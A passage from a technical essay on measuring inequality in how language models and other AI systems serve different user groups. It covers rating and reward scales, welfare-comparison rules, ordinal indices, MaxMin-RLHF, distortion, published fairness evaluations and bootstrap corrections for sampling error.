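P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = e^r(y₁) / (e^r(y₁) + e^r(y₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))).

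In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains a language model to produce answers with high reward scores.

Ratings have no natural zero. Suppose two groups of users rate two models on a scale from 1 to 5, and their average ratings are 2 and 3 for model J and 3 and 4.6 for model K. Numbering the same five options from 0 to 4 lowers every average by 1.

| | Gini, ratings from 1 to 5 | Gini, ratings from 0 to 4 | Gap |
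|---|---|---|---|
| Model J | 0.100 | 0.167 | 1.0 |
| Model K | 0.105 | 0.143 | 1.6 |
| More unequal model | K | J | K |

The new numbering reverses the Gini comparison, even though no one's opinion has changed. If the units are people, it also turns every lowest rating into a zero, which makes the Atkinson index uninformative at an inequality aversion of 1 or more.

The renumbering doesn't change the gap between the groups' averages, but using that gap requires assuming that the steps between ratings are equal. Suppose everyone in one group chooses 3, while half of a second group chooses 2 and half chooses 5. The averages are 3 and 3.5, so the first group appears worse served. If the five options were really worth 1, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5, the averages would be 4 and 3.5, and the second group would be worse served. Researchers often assume equal steps without justifying this. *Personalization,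 Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), for example, compares models' survey answers with people's by measuring distances between positions on the answer scale.

Reward scores have an arbitrary zero too. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the choices the reward model predicts, but it can change the Gini. If the average rewards of two groups are 2 and 4, their Gini is 0.167. Adding 10 to every score lowers it to 0.038, and subtracting 3 instead makes the mean zero and the Gini undefined.

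The constant can differ for every prompt, because people only compare answers to the same prompt. If two groups ask different questions, the comparisons do not determine the gap between their average rewards. An evaluator can remove the constant by subtracting the score of a reference answer to each prompt. The unit is still a problem because it depends on how consistently people choose. If careful raters pick the better of two answers 90% of the time and hurried raters 60%, the fitted differences in reward are 2.2 and 0.4, even if the better answer helps both groups equally.

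Win rates have a true zero and a common unit, but they measure how often a model beats an opponent rather than how satisfied each group is. Their Gini therefore depends on the opponent. Suppose a model's reward exceeds its opponent's by 1 for one group and by 0 for another. Its win rates are 73% and 50%, with a Gini of 0.094. Against a second opponent whose reward is 1 higher than the first's for both groups, the same model's win rates are 50% and 27%, and the Gini is 0.150. A win rate also counts a slight preference as much as a strong one.

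| Data | Changes that lose no information | Suitable measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings in ordered categories | Any relabelling that keeps the order | Indices built for ordered categories |
| Ratings with equal steps | A new unit, or adding a constant to every rating | Gap, variance, absolute Gini |
| Rewards minus a reference answer's reward | A new unit for all groups together | Gap and variance; relative indices only if every value is positive and the reference is a meaningful zero |
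| Win rates against a fixed opponent | Switching between fractions and percentages | Gini, Theil and Atkinson, as measures of inequality in wins |
| Rankings by each person, or a separate reward model for each group | A different change for each person or group | No inequality index |

### Comparing one person's satisfaction with another's

The problem in the last row of the table is an old one in welfare economics. Kenneth Arrow held that we can say which of two options a person prefers, but cannot compare one person's welfare with another's. If so, no rule for combining people's rankings of more than two options meets a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that no individual dictates the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen replaced the rankings with numbers and asked which changes to the numbers preserve the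 information in them. For instance, if we cannot compare people's welfare levels, adding a constant to one person's numbers loses no information. A rule for combining people's welfare is legitimate only if none of these changes alters its result.

In a small example, two groups have satisfaction of 2 and 8 under model S, and 4 and 5 under model T. An evaluator could apply one of the usual rules and choose the model with the higher total, the higher Nash product (the groups' values multiplied together) or the higher score for its worst-off group.

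| | Total | Nash product | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: S (2, 8), T (4, 5) | S, 10 to 9 | T, 20 to 16 | T, 4 to 2 |
| First group's values times 5: S (10, 8), T (20, 5) | T, 25 to 18 | T, 100 to 80 | S, 8 to 5 |
| First group's values plus 10: S (12, 8), T (14, 5) | S, 20 to 19 | S, 96 to 70 | S, 8 to 5 |

The total requires a common unit but no zero point, so adding 10 to one group's values does not affect the choice. The Nash product requires a zero point for each group but no common unit, because multiplying one group's values by 5 multiplies both models' products by 5. The worst-group score requires comparable levels, and either of these changes can alter its choice. However, its choice stays the same if both groups' values are relabelled in the same way and their order is kept. If every 8 becomes a 6, T has the higher total instead of S, and if every 8 becomes a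 12, S has the higher product instead of T. T has the higher worst-group score in both cases. Leximin, which breaks ties by comparing the next-worst scores, requires no more information than the worst-group score. Both leximin and the worst-group score require more when the scores are group averages, since averaging members' ratings requires a common unit.

The Nash product ranks models in the same order as Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent at an inequality aversion of 1. At aversions between 0 and 1, the equivalent is one of the rules that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls prioritarian, which need both a zero and a common unit. The Atkinson index needs both even at an aversion of 1, because it divides by the mean. For model S, the index drops from 0.20 to 0.006 when the first group's values are multiplied by 5, and multiplying them by 4 would make the two groups equal.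 Without a common scale, the Nash product can still help to choose a model, but no index can establish that one group is better served than another.

According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues (2024) learned a separate reward for each party and optimised a shared model for Nash, utilitarian and egalitarian objectives. A developer who does this with comparisons alone has to choose the zero point and unit of each party's reward scale, because comparisons don't determine them. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) describes this as a preparatory stage in which an observer selects comparable numbers for everyone, and others may disagree with the selection. Sen's framework shows which value judgements are compatible, but it doesn't supply the numbers.

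One way to set the zero point of a welfare scale is to compare the model with chance. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) measures a person's welfare relative to a random choice between two options. If the person values the first option d more than the second and the model picks the first with probability p, welfare is d(p − ½), averaged over the decisions the model faces. The paper then derives training objectives that maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group, with protecting the worst-off person as a special case.

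Welfare on this scale is negative for anyone the model serves worse than chance, which rules out the Nash product and can make relative indices meaningless. An evaluator can still count the people below zero, which requires agreement about what zero means but not a common unit of welfare. Because the count ignores how far below zero people are, it is better for checking whether a model meets a minimum standard than for fully comparing models.

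### Indices for ordered categories

If ratings show only an order, neither the mean nor the distance from it has a fixed value. Economists who study health and happiness have the same problem with survey answers. Jenkins (2020), in *Comparing distributions of ordinal data*, criticises the widespread use of the standard deviation for such answers and reviews the alternatives.

Allison and Foster proposed in 2004 that inequality be measured around the median instead of the mean. In their approach, as *Inequality Measurement for Ordered Response Health Data* (Abul Naga and Yalcin, 2007) summarises it, a distribution becomes more unequal when people move away from the median category without changing it. This ordering does not depend on the labels, but it can rank two distributions only if they have the same median. Allison and Foster's index, the mean of the upper half minus the mean of the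 lower half, does depend on the labels. The average jump index avoids this by averaging the number of categories between each person and the median, then dividing by the maximum possible average. Abul Naga and Yalcin's indices can give more weight to the lower half, which suits an evaluator who worries most about dissatisfied users.

Cowell and Flachaire (2017), in *Inequality with Ordinal Data*, use no median. They replace each rating with a status, which in the downward-looking version is the share of people whose rating is the same or lower. Someone with the top rating has a status of 1. In the upward-looking version, status is the share with the same or a higher rating. With sᵢ for person i's status, the simplest index in the family is

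I₀ = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln sᵢ,

which is zero when everyone gives the same rating. A parameter α between 0 and 1 produces the other members, and lower values make the index more sensitive to people with low status.

The table applies these indices to ten people who rate a model on a five-point scale.

| Ratings | Average jump index | I₀, downward-looking | I₀, upward-looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people choose 1, five choose 5 | 1.00 | 0.347 | 0.347 |
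| Two people choose each rating | 0.60 | 0.652 | 0.652 |
| One person chooses 1, nine choose 5 | 0.20 | 0.230 | 0.095 |
| Nine people choose 1, one chooses 5 | 0.20 | 0.095 | 0.230 |

The average jump index, which is based on the median, is highest when a model splits its users into two opposite camps. It therefore fits better than I₀ if the concern is a model that serves half its users very well and the rest badly. I₀ is higher when ratings are spread evenly than when users are split this way, because it gives everyone in the same camp the same status. The downward-looking version of I₀ suits someone who thinks one dissatisfied user among nine satisfied ones is worse than one satisfied user among nine dissatisfied ones.

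All these indices are anonymous, so they do not show which group gave the low ratings. To compare groups, an evaluator can check what share of each group falls at or below each rating. If that share is never higher in group A than in group B, and is lower for at least one rating, then A has the higher average under any numerical labels that keep the ratings in order. Jenkins applied this test to the life satisfaction of 275,336 British adults. Married people ranked above those who had never married and above those who were separated, divorced or widowed. The test did not rank the other two groups against each other, because each had the lower share at some ratings.

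### Groups whose preferences models serve unequally

Kirk and colleagues used their ratings to study how the choice of raters affects everyone else. They repeatedly drew a group of people, picked the model that group rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited various populations. Some groups had 10 to 100 people drawn from samples designed to represent the United States or Britain. Others had 100 people who were all men, all white or all aged 45 and over.

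Smaller samples were more likely to choose a worse model. In the American data, a panel of white people seemed to choose better models for the population as a whole than a representative panel of the same size, but worse ones for people who were not white. An evaluator who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the white panel. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among the models shown, usually four, so a single model leaves many people with an answer they like less than another on offer. That finding is more lasting than the rankings of particular models, which are out of date because the conversations took place in late 2023. The participants were all English-speaking online workers.

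A reward model trained on pooled comparisons can fail to reflect a minority's preferences at all. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences and varied how many of each were in the training data. They measured how often the reward model correctly predicted each group's choices. They then trained the language model Tulu2-7B on the rewards and used GPT-4 to compare its answers with the original model's.

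| Majority users per minority user | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| 6 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

When majority users outnumbered minority users by at least two to one, the reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than chance, and training made the answers worse for the minority. MaxMin-RLHF instead sorts users into clusters, learns a reward model for each, and trains the language model to raise the lowest group's reward. Both groups then preferred the trained model. The win rates come from 50 test prompts and simulated users, so small differences between rows mean little, but the drop in the reward model's accuracy for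 the minority is large and steady.

As printed, the algorithm for the max-min objective finds the worst-served group by comparing average rewards from separate reward models. But preference comparisons within a group don't determine the zero point of its reward model, so adding a constant to one group's rewards could change which group counts as worst served without changing any predicted preference. The developer has to set the zero points first, for instance by giving the original model's answers a reward of zero for every group.

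*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) minimises the largest training loss of any group, where the loss measures how badly the model predicts that group's choices. This avoids having to choose a zero point for satisfaction, because the loss depends only on differences between answers. But the loss doesn't measure how satisfied a group is. A group whose members disagree has a high loss under any model, so training may concentrate on a group it can't help much.

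Comparisons can also mislead a developer about average satisfaction. Suppose 60% of users value answer A at 0.6 and answer B at 0.5, and the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. A wins 60% of comparisons, but its average value is 0.36 and B's is 0.70. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures this loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained model's average utility. Nash learning from human feedback, named after Nash's equilibrium rather than the Nash product, looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in comparisons. It has the lowest distortion possible. Standard RLHF does worse, and its distortion has no upper limit for some ways of selecting the pairs of answers.

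If utilities run from 0 to 1 and β measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more, the lowest possible distortion is

(β/2) · (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1).

It rises from 1.08 at β = 1 to 5.0 at β = 10. More reliable choices make the problem worse because a person who always picks the better answer reveals nothing about how much better it is.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends this guarantee to every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. Its method gives different answers to users in different groups and learns from one comparison per user. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. At 1.28, the best single choice for that group would have given its members 28% more utility than they received. The coffee data allowed a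 check against actual ratings, but four drinks are a much simpler set of options than a chatbot's possible answers.

Each group's distortion is the ratio of the rating its best option would have earned to its actual average rating, so groups don't need to share a common unit. The rating scale does need a meaningful zero, because shifting the scale changes the ratio. If a group's average rating is 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 and its best option would have earned 3, the distortion is 1.5. On a scale from 0 to 4, the same ratings become 1 and 2, and the distortion is 2.

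Researchers have applied income inequality indices to a related quantity, the agreement between models' answers and people's values. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* reports the Gini across countries for models trained in different ways. A Llama-2-7B model trained on human preferences averaged 0.828, with a Gini of 0.019. A Mistral-7B model trained on GPT's preferences averaged 0.558, with a Gini of 0.021. The Mistral model is slightly more unequal by the Gini, but the Llama model is more unequal by standard deviation (0.029 versus 0.021, calculated from the published coefficients of variation). The Gini ranking depends on treating a score of zero as a real absence of agreement.

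*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) scores the agreement between each European survey participant and each of ten models from 0 to 1, then subtracts each model's overall average from its average for each group. The overall averages ranged from 0.581 to 0.745, and subtracting them lets one compare groups across models. Agreement is only a proxy for satisfaction, since people may not want a chatbot to share their opinions.

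### Low expectations and expensive tastes

Even a perfect scale would measure only satisfaction, which depends on what people expect. Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly in English and 60% in another language, whose speakers have never had a better chatbot, and both groups rate it 4 out of 5. The Gini of satisfaction is zero, while the Gini of accuracy is 0.10. Philosophers call preferences that have adjusted to poor conditions "adaptive".

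Expensive tastes cause the opposite problem. If lawyers rate a chatbot 3 because they expect a source for every sentence, and other users rate it 4, a developer using a worst-group objective will focus on the lawyers, even though they may already get more accurate answers than anyone else. The lawyers have a stronger claim to this effort if they need the sources to avoid misleading a court than if they simply like having them.

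Evaluators often make ratings comparable by rescaling them so that each person's least preferred answer counts as 0 and their most preferred as 1, which can further hide low expectations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such scaling can give comparisons an empirical meaning but runs into the problems of adaptive preferences and expensive tastes. If every available model works badly in someone's language, the least bad answer still counts as full satisfaction. Distortion has the same weakness, because a group that receives the best of several poor answers has a distortion of 1.

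Measures of what people receive are easier to compare than measures of how they feel about it. For a chatbot, what people receive includes accuracy, waiting time and how often it refuses to answer. These measures can differ from satisfaction even when users don't have low expectations. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), a voice system built on GPT-4o-mini completed 64.1% of the steps in its tasks and one built on Gemini-2.5-Flash completed 61.2%, but users rated the Gemini system higher, with an average of 4.43 against 4.27 on a six-point scale. Kirk and colleagues also warn that preferences can conflict with people's own interests, as when users want a chatbot to seem human despite evidence that this can harm them.

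Evaluators can measure little about a wedding speech except what people think of it. An evaluator can ask every group to rate the same few speeches and see whether one group gives lower ratings throughout. That group may be stricter, or it may like these speeches less, and the evaluator cannot tell which from the ratings alone. Asking people what a better speech would contain can help, because a strict rater and a badly served one are likely to give different answers.

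## Disagreement and sampling error in real evaluations

The Gini and Theil indices happen to disagree on models X and Y, which are invented examples. Published evaluations show how often the choice of index matters for real models. Unlike invented scores, real scores also contain sampling error, because evaluators estimate each group's accuracy from a limited number of test items. Chance alone makes those estimates differ.

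### Seven indices for brain-tumour models

*Fairboard* assesses 18 models that outline brain tumours on MRI scans. The researchers ran the models on 648 patients and analysed inequality among 576 of them. They scored the outlines of four tumour regions in seven ways, giving 28 measures, and calculated seven inequality indices across patients for each measure: the Gini, the Theil, the Atkinson with an inequality aversion of 0.5, generalized entropy with α = 2, a version of the coefficient of variation, the Hoover index and the Palma ratio. The Hoover index is the share of all benefit that would have to move between patients to make everyone equal. The Palma ratio divides the share of benefit going to the top 10% by the share going to the bottom 40%.

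More accurate models tended to serve groups more equally on all seven indices, and one model from a 2023 competition ranked first for both accuracy and equality. The paper combines the indices into a single equity rank and does not report how often the indices ranked two models differently.

Agreement among these seven indices is weaker evidence than it seems. Generalized entropy with α = 2 is half the squared coefficient of variation, so the two always produce the same ranking, and a pooled rank counts that ranking twice. The Hoover index does not change after a transfer between two patients on the same side of the mean, nor does the Palma ratio after a transfer within the bottom 40%.

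For indices that are undefined when a score is zero, the researchers shifted the lowest value in the distribution to 0.000001. Under one reading, they added a millionth to every score in any set that contained a zero, which breaks scale invariance because the result then depends on whether scores are fractions or percentages. The effect is tiny at an inequality aversion of 0.5, but at 1 or more the added millionth could dominate the Atkinson index.

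Moving every set of scores down until the lowest is a millionth instead does more damage. The index then depends almost entirely on how far each patient's score is above the lowest one. This makes it nearly relative and absolute at once, and no such index can respect transfers. For example, lowering all of model X's scores by 0.30 gives 0, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.40, with a Gini of 0.25. Suppose 0.10 first moves from a better-served group to the worst-served one, so that the scores are 0.40, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.70. Lowering these by 0.40 gives 0, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.30, with a Gini of 0.31, so the index rises even though the transfer made the groups more equal.

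The researchers also applied the same indices to scores that rise with quality, such as the overlap between the model's outline and an expert's, and to two errors measured as distances. The transfer principle and scale invariance still apply to distances, but the Atkinson and Theil indices then respond most to differences among the patients a model serves best. The distances give better evidence that accurate models serve patients more evenly, because they have no ceiling like the one on overlap, which by itself makes accurate models look more equal.

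Differences between patients accounted for 31% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the measure, while differences between models accounted for only 4% to 22%. An inequality index computed across patients therefore mostly reflects how much harder some tumours are to outline than others.

### Four indices across 59 countries

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* publishes enough detail to check whether its indices agree. The researchers asked nine open models to answer 160 questions from the World Values Survey as members of particular groups, such as young women in Egypt. They defined accuracy as 1 minus a measure of the distance between the model's predicted answers and the real ones, averaged for each country. They then calculated the gap, ratio, coefficient of variation and Gini across countries, and reported "strong convergence" among the four.

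The table gives each model's rank, with 1 for the most equal.

| Model | Mean accuracy | Gap | Ratio | Coefficient of variation | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.675 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.627 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.642 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.539 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.623 | 6 | 5= | 5 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.628 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
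| GLM-4-9B | 0.739 | 9 | 5= | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.538 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |

The same two models are the most equal on all four measures, but three different models are the least equal, depending on the measure. The coefficient of variation and the Gini rank only one of the 36 pairs of models differently, while the gap and the Gini rank seven differently. GLM-4-9B has the widest gap, but it also has the highest mean accuracy, which lowers its relative inequality.

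The measures disagreed more in a second test, which used a different survey and 20 countries. Qwen2.5-3B ranked as the most equal of the nine models by the gap but eighth by the Gini. It was also the least accurate, so its narrow gap was large relative to its mean accuracy.

The choice of index mattered much less when the researchers changed how they used a model. In one experiment, they gave each model real survey answers from the group it was imitating and tried four methods of selecting those answers, for 36 combinations of model and method. All four measures showed more equality in 33 combinations and less in one. In the other two, both with Qwen2.5-7B, the gap and the ratio showed less equality while the coefficient of variation and the Gini showed more. "Strong convergence" therefore fairly describes the effects of this intervention, but not the ranking of similar models.

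### Whether gaps between languages are stable

Uppadhyay and colleagues tested seven open models on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages. Their inequality indices could rank the same model very differently. On reasoning tasks, Qwen3.5-122B was the third most equal model by the Gini and the least equal by the coefficient of variation. A few languages scoring far below the rest would explain this, because the coefficient of variation responds more strongly to such low scores than the Gini does.

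The researchers mainly wanted to explain the gaps between languages, but first they checked that the gaps were real. If the gaps were due to chance, different models would struggle with different languages, so the researchers measured how closely the seven models agreed in ranking the languages. They used Kendall's W, which is 1 for complete agreement and averages about 0.14 for seven random rankings. They report values from 0.31 to 0.91, with a median of about 0.75.

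The published p-values cast doubt on this test. A comparison of 62 languages has 61 degrees of freedom, but the p-values correspond to six, however many languages are compared. Six is the right number for comparing seven models. Either the p-values use the wrong degrees of freedom, or the test ranked the models instead of the languages, in which case high agreement would show only that the same models do best in most languages.

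The better evidence is that the gaps follow language resources. The researchers sorted languages into five tiers by how much text and labelled data exist for them. Average scores rose with each tier, from 0.432 in the lowest to 0.680 in the highest on understanding tasks, and from 0.382 to 0.714 on reasoning tasks. The pattern remained after they put scores from each benchmark on a common scale, and all ten pairs of tiers differed significantly. These tests overstate the certainty because they treat scores as independent, even though each language contributes many. But random error would not produce a steady rise with the amount of data available. Two models, Sarvam-30B and GPT-OSS-20B, did not show the full pattern on reasoning tasks because their scores were similar across the lower tiers.

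The researchers also estimated the size of the gaps with noise removed. They modelled each score as

score = overall mean + benchmark effect + language effect + model effect + noise.

The standard deviation of the language effects was 0.078 on understanding tasks and 0.088 on reasoning tasks. Script, language family, resources and distance from English accounted for 79% of the variance in these effects for understanding and 92% for reasoning. In a fuller version of the statistical model, noise made up 6.3% of the total variance in understanding scores and 13.8% in reasoning scores. This noise includes both sampling error and any real effect specific to a combination of model, language and benchmark, because each combination has only one score.

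### Why chance looks like inequality

Suppose a model has the same true accuracy for two groups. Over repeated tests, sometimes one group scores higher and sometimes the other, so the difference averages out to zero. But a disparity measure ignores the direction of the difference, so a gap of 0.05 either way counts as inequality and the measure's average is above zero.

Sampling error can substantially raise a measured Gini. If a model's true accuracy is 0.80 for each of 100 groups and each group has 50 test items, the standard error of a group's score is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 50) = 0.057. The average absolute difference between two such scores is about 1.13 standard errors, or 0.064. Dividing this by twice the mean accuracy gives an expected Gini of 0.04, although the true Gini is zero. That is higher than any of the nine models' Ginis across 59 countries, which ranged from 0.016 to 0.031.

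| Groups | Test items per group | Expected Gini | Expected gap | Expected worst-group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 0.011 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.036 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.040 | 0.28 | 0.65 |

The first and last rows both use 5,000 test items. An evaluator who divided the same items into 10 age groups and then into 100 languages would conclude that the model is far more unequal by language, even though it serves every age group and every language equally well. With 100 groups, the worst score would be about 70% of the best, which would fail the four-fifths rule.

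Sampling error inflates the Gini less when the real differences between groups are large. If the true accuracies of the 100 groups have a standard deviation of 0.05, their Gini is about 0.035 and the measured Gini is about 0.053. Sampling error adds 0.018 here, compared with 0.04 when the groups are identical.

Survey samples can create the same problem. The value-simulation study included some subgroups with as few as 11 respondents. Small samples inflate the measured distance between predicted and real answers on average, so countries with smaller subgroups may appear to be simulated less accurately than they are.

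### How to correct the variance

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six measures of disparity. Five were already used in fairness research or software: the gap, the ratio of best to worst, the largest distance of any group from the mean, the mean absolute deviation and generalized entropy. The sixth, the variance, was their addition. They simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into 5 to 150 groups, with the groups' true accuracies spread evenly between a lower limit and 0.90. Averaged over 1,000 simulations, all six measures were too high, and the error grew with the number of groups.

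For the variance, they could calculate the error exactly. Let Y_k be the measured accuracy of group k, μ_k its true accuracy, σ_k² the sampling variance of Y_k, and K the number of groups. The sum of squared distances from the mean is

Σ(Y_k − Ȳ)² = ΣY_k² − KȲ².

Sampling error adds σ_k² to the expected value of each Y_k², and Σσ_k²/K² to that of Ȳ². The whole sum therefore rises by Σσ_k² − Σσ_k²/K. Dividing by K − 1, as one does for a sample variance, gives

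expected measured variance = true variance + (1/K) Σσ_k².

The excess is the average sampling variance, which is 0.0032 for 100 groups with 50 items each. To correct for it, the evaluator estimates each group's sampling variance as Y_k(1 − Y_k)/n_k, where n_k is the group's number of test items, and subtracts the average of these estimates. If the result is negative, the evaluator reports zero. The statistician William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954.

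The formula assumes that errors in different groups are independent, which is false when a benchmark contains the same questions in several languages. An unusually hard set of questions then lowers every language's score together without adding to the differences between languages, so subtracting the full sampling variance removes too much. The formula also fails for groups with a single test item, which can only score 0 or 1. Y_k(1 − Y_k) is then zero, so the formula treats these scores as exact even though they are the least reliable.

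### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

An evaluator also needs an interval around the estimate. The usual tool is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples each group's test results with replacement, recalculates the statistic each time, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the values.

The bootstrap treats the measured accuracies as the true ones. If two equal groups happened to score 0.74 and 0.86, every new sample starts from a difference of 0.12 and then adds sampling error of its own. The variance of a resampled score Y_k* is

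2μ_k(1 − μ_k)/n_k − μ_k(1 − μ_k)/n_k²,

almost twice the original sampling variance. For 100 groups at 0.80, the variance between groups in the new samples averages 0.0063. Subtracting the sampling variance once leaves about 0.003, when the right answer is zero.

Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both rounds of error from each new sample, using the formula above with the resampled accuracy in place of μ_k. They tested this "double-corrected estimator" on 100 groups, which had either 50 people each or between 10 and 90 people each. The true accuracies were either all 0.80 or spread evenly from 0.10 to 0.90. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true variance in 1,000 simulations.

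| Group sizes | True accuracies | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups were truly equal, the ordinary bootstrap interval never included zero, so an evaluator using it would have reported a significant disparity every time.

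They then applied the method to the Adult data set, whose 48,842 records come from the 1994 US census. Their income classifier was 87.3% accurate on the 30% of people they held back for testing. Some groups in the test set were tiny. People over 85 made up 0.1% of it, or about 15 people, and American Indian and Eskimo people made up 0.9%.

The correction mattered most for the true positive rate, the share of high earners whom the classifier identified. This rate uses only the high earners in each group, so its samples are even smaller. The uncorrected intervals for race and age both excluded zero, which suggested clear disparities, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. Whether the classifier treats the groups equally remains unknown, because 15 people are too few to detect even a large gap.

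The same correction works for generalized entropy with α = 2 and for the coefficient of variation, because both depend only on the variance and the mean. Even with a correction, small samples may not be enough to rank two models. At α = 2, the index is 0.042 for model X and 0.047 for model Y. If each group had 50 test items and each model answered a separate random set of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.023, more than four times the difference. The evaluator would need about 3,900 items per group for the difference to reach two standard errors.

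### Better estimates for small groups

Newer methods improve the estimate for each group instead of correcting the index. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses regression to estimate performance for very small groups, such as older women of one race, with a confidence interval for each. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) estimates all the groups' scores together and can use outside data, for example from the model's developer or its other customers. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) adjusts a small group's results using those of a reference group, which reduced the error for all 15 metrics tested.

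These estimates can be more accurate for individual groups but still give the wrong index, because many such methods pull uncertain scores towards the average and therefore towards each other. In the example with a true standard deviation of 0.05 and 50 items per group, the true Gini is 0.035 and the raw scores give 0.053. The standard formula for shrinking scores towards the mean would lower the Gini to about 0.023. Using a reference group carries a similar risk, because the estimate for a small group that the model serves badly may end up too close to the estimate for a large group that it serves well.

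Other methods test for a disparity directly. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) gives a confidence region and a test for the true disparity, such as the difference between a group's performance and the population average. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for extremely small samples, and that ignoring estimation error can raise false alarms and hide real harm in large groups.

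### Which measures suffer most, and what to report

Sampling error distorts the gap, the ratio and the worst-group score most when there are many groups, because each extra group is another chance of an extreme result. With 50 items per group and no true difference between groups, going from 10 groups to 100 raises the expected gap from 0.17 to 0.28 but the expected Gini only from 0.036 to 0.040.

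Relative indices of error are even less reliable when accuracy is close to 100%. If 100 groups all have a true accuracy of 0.98 and 50 test items each, the average group has one wrong answer, and many have none or two. The expected Gini of accuracy is 0.01, but the expected Gini of error is about 0.5. Atkinson indices with an inequality aversion of 1 or more have a similar weakness at low accuracy, since they reach their maximum if one small group scores zero by chance.

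A report on disparities should give the number of test items for each group so readers can see which scores are rough estimates. Leaving out small groups would make the index more stable, but it would also hide the people the evaluator knows least about.

An evaluation should report the raw index, a corrected estimate and an interval. The double-corrected bootstrap provides the interval for the variance. For the Gini and other indices without a simple correction, the evaluator can simulate a model that is equally accurate for every group, using the real group sizes, and publish the index that chance alone would produce. A measured Gini of 0.05 is weak evidence of unequal accuracy if the simulation gives 0.04, but much stronger evidence if it gives 0.005.

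Finally, the report should include a second index that can rank models differently from the first. The coefficient of variation and generalized entropy with α = 2 always rank models in the same order, so reporting both adds nothing. Reporting the Gini with the gap would have shown that Qwen2.5-3B was first of nine by one measure and eighth by the other.
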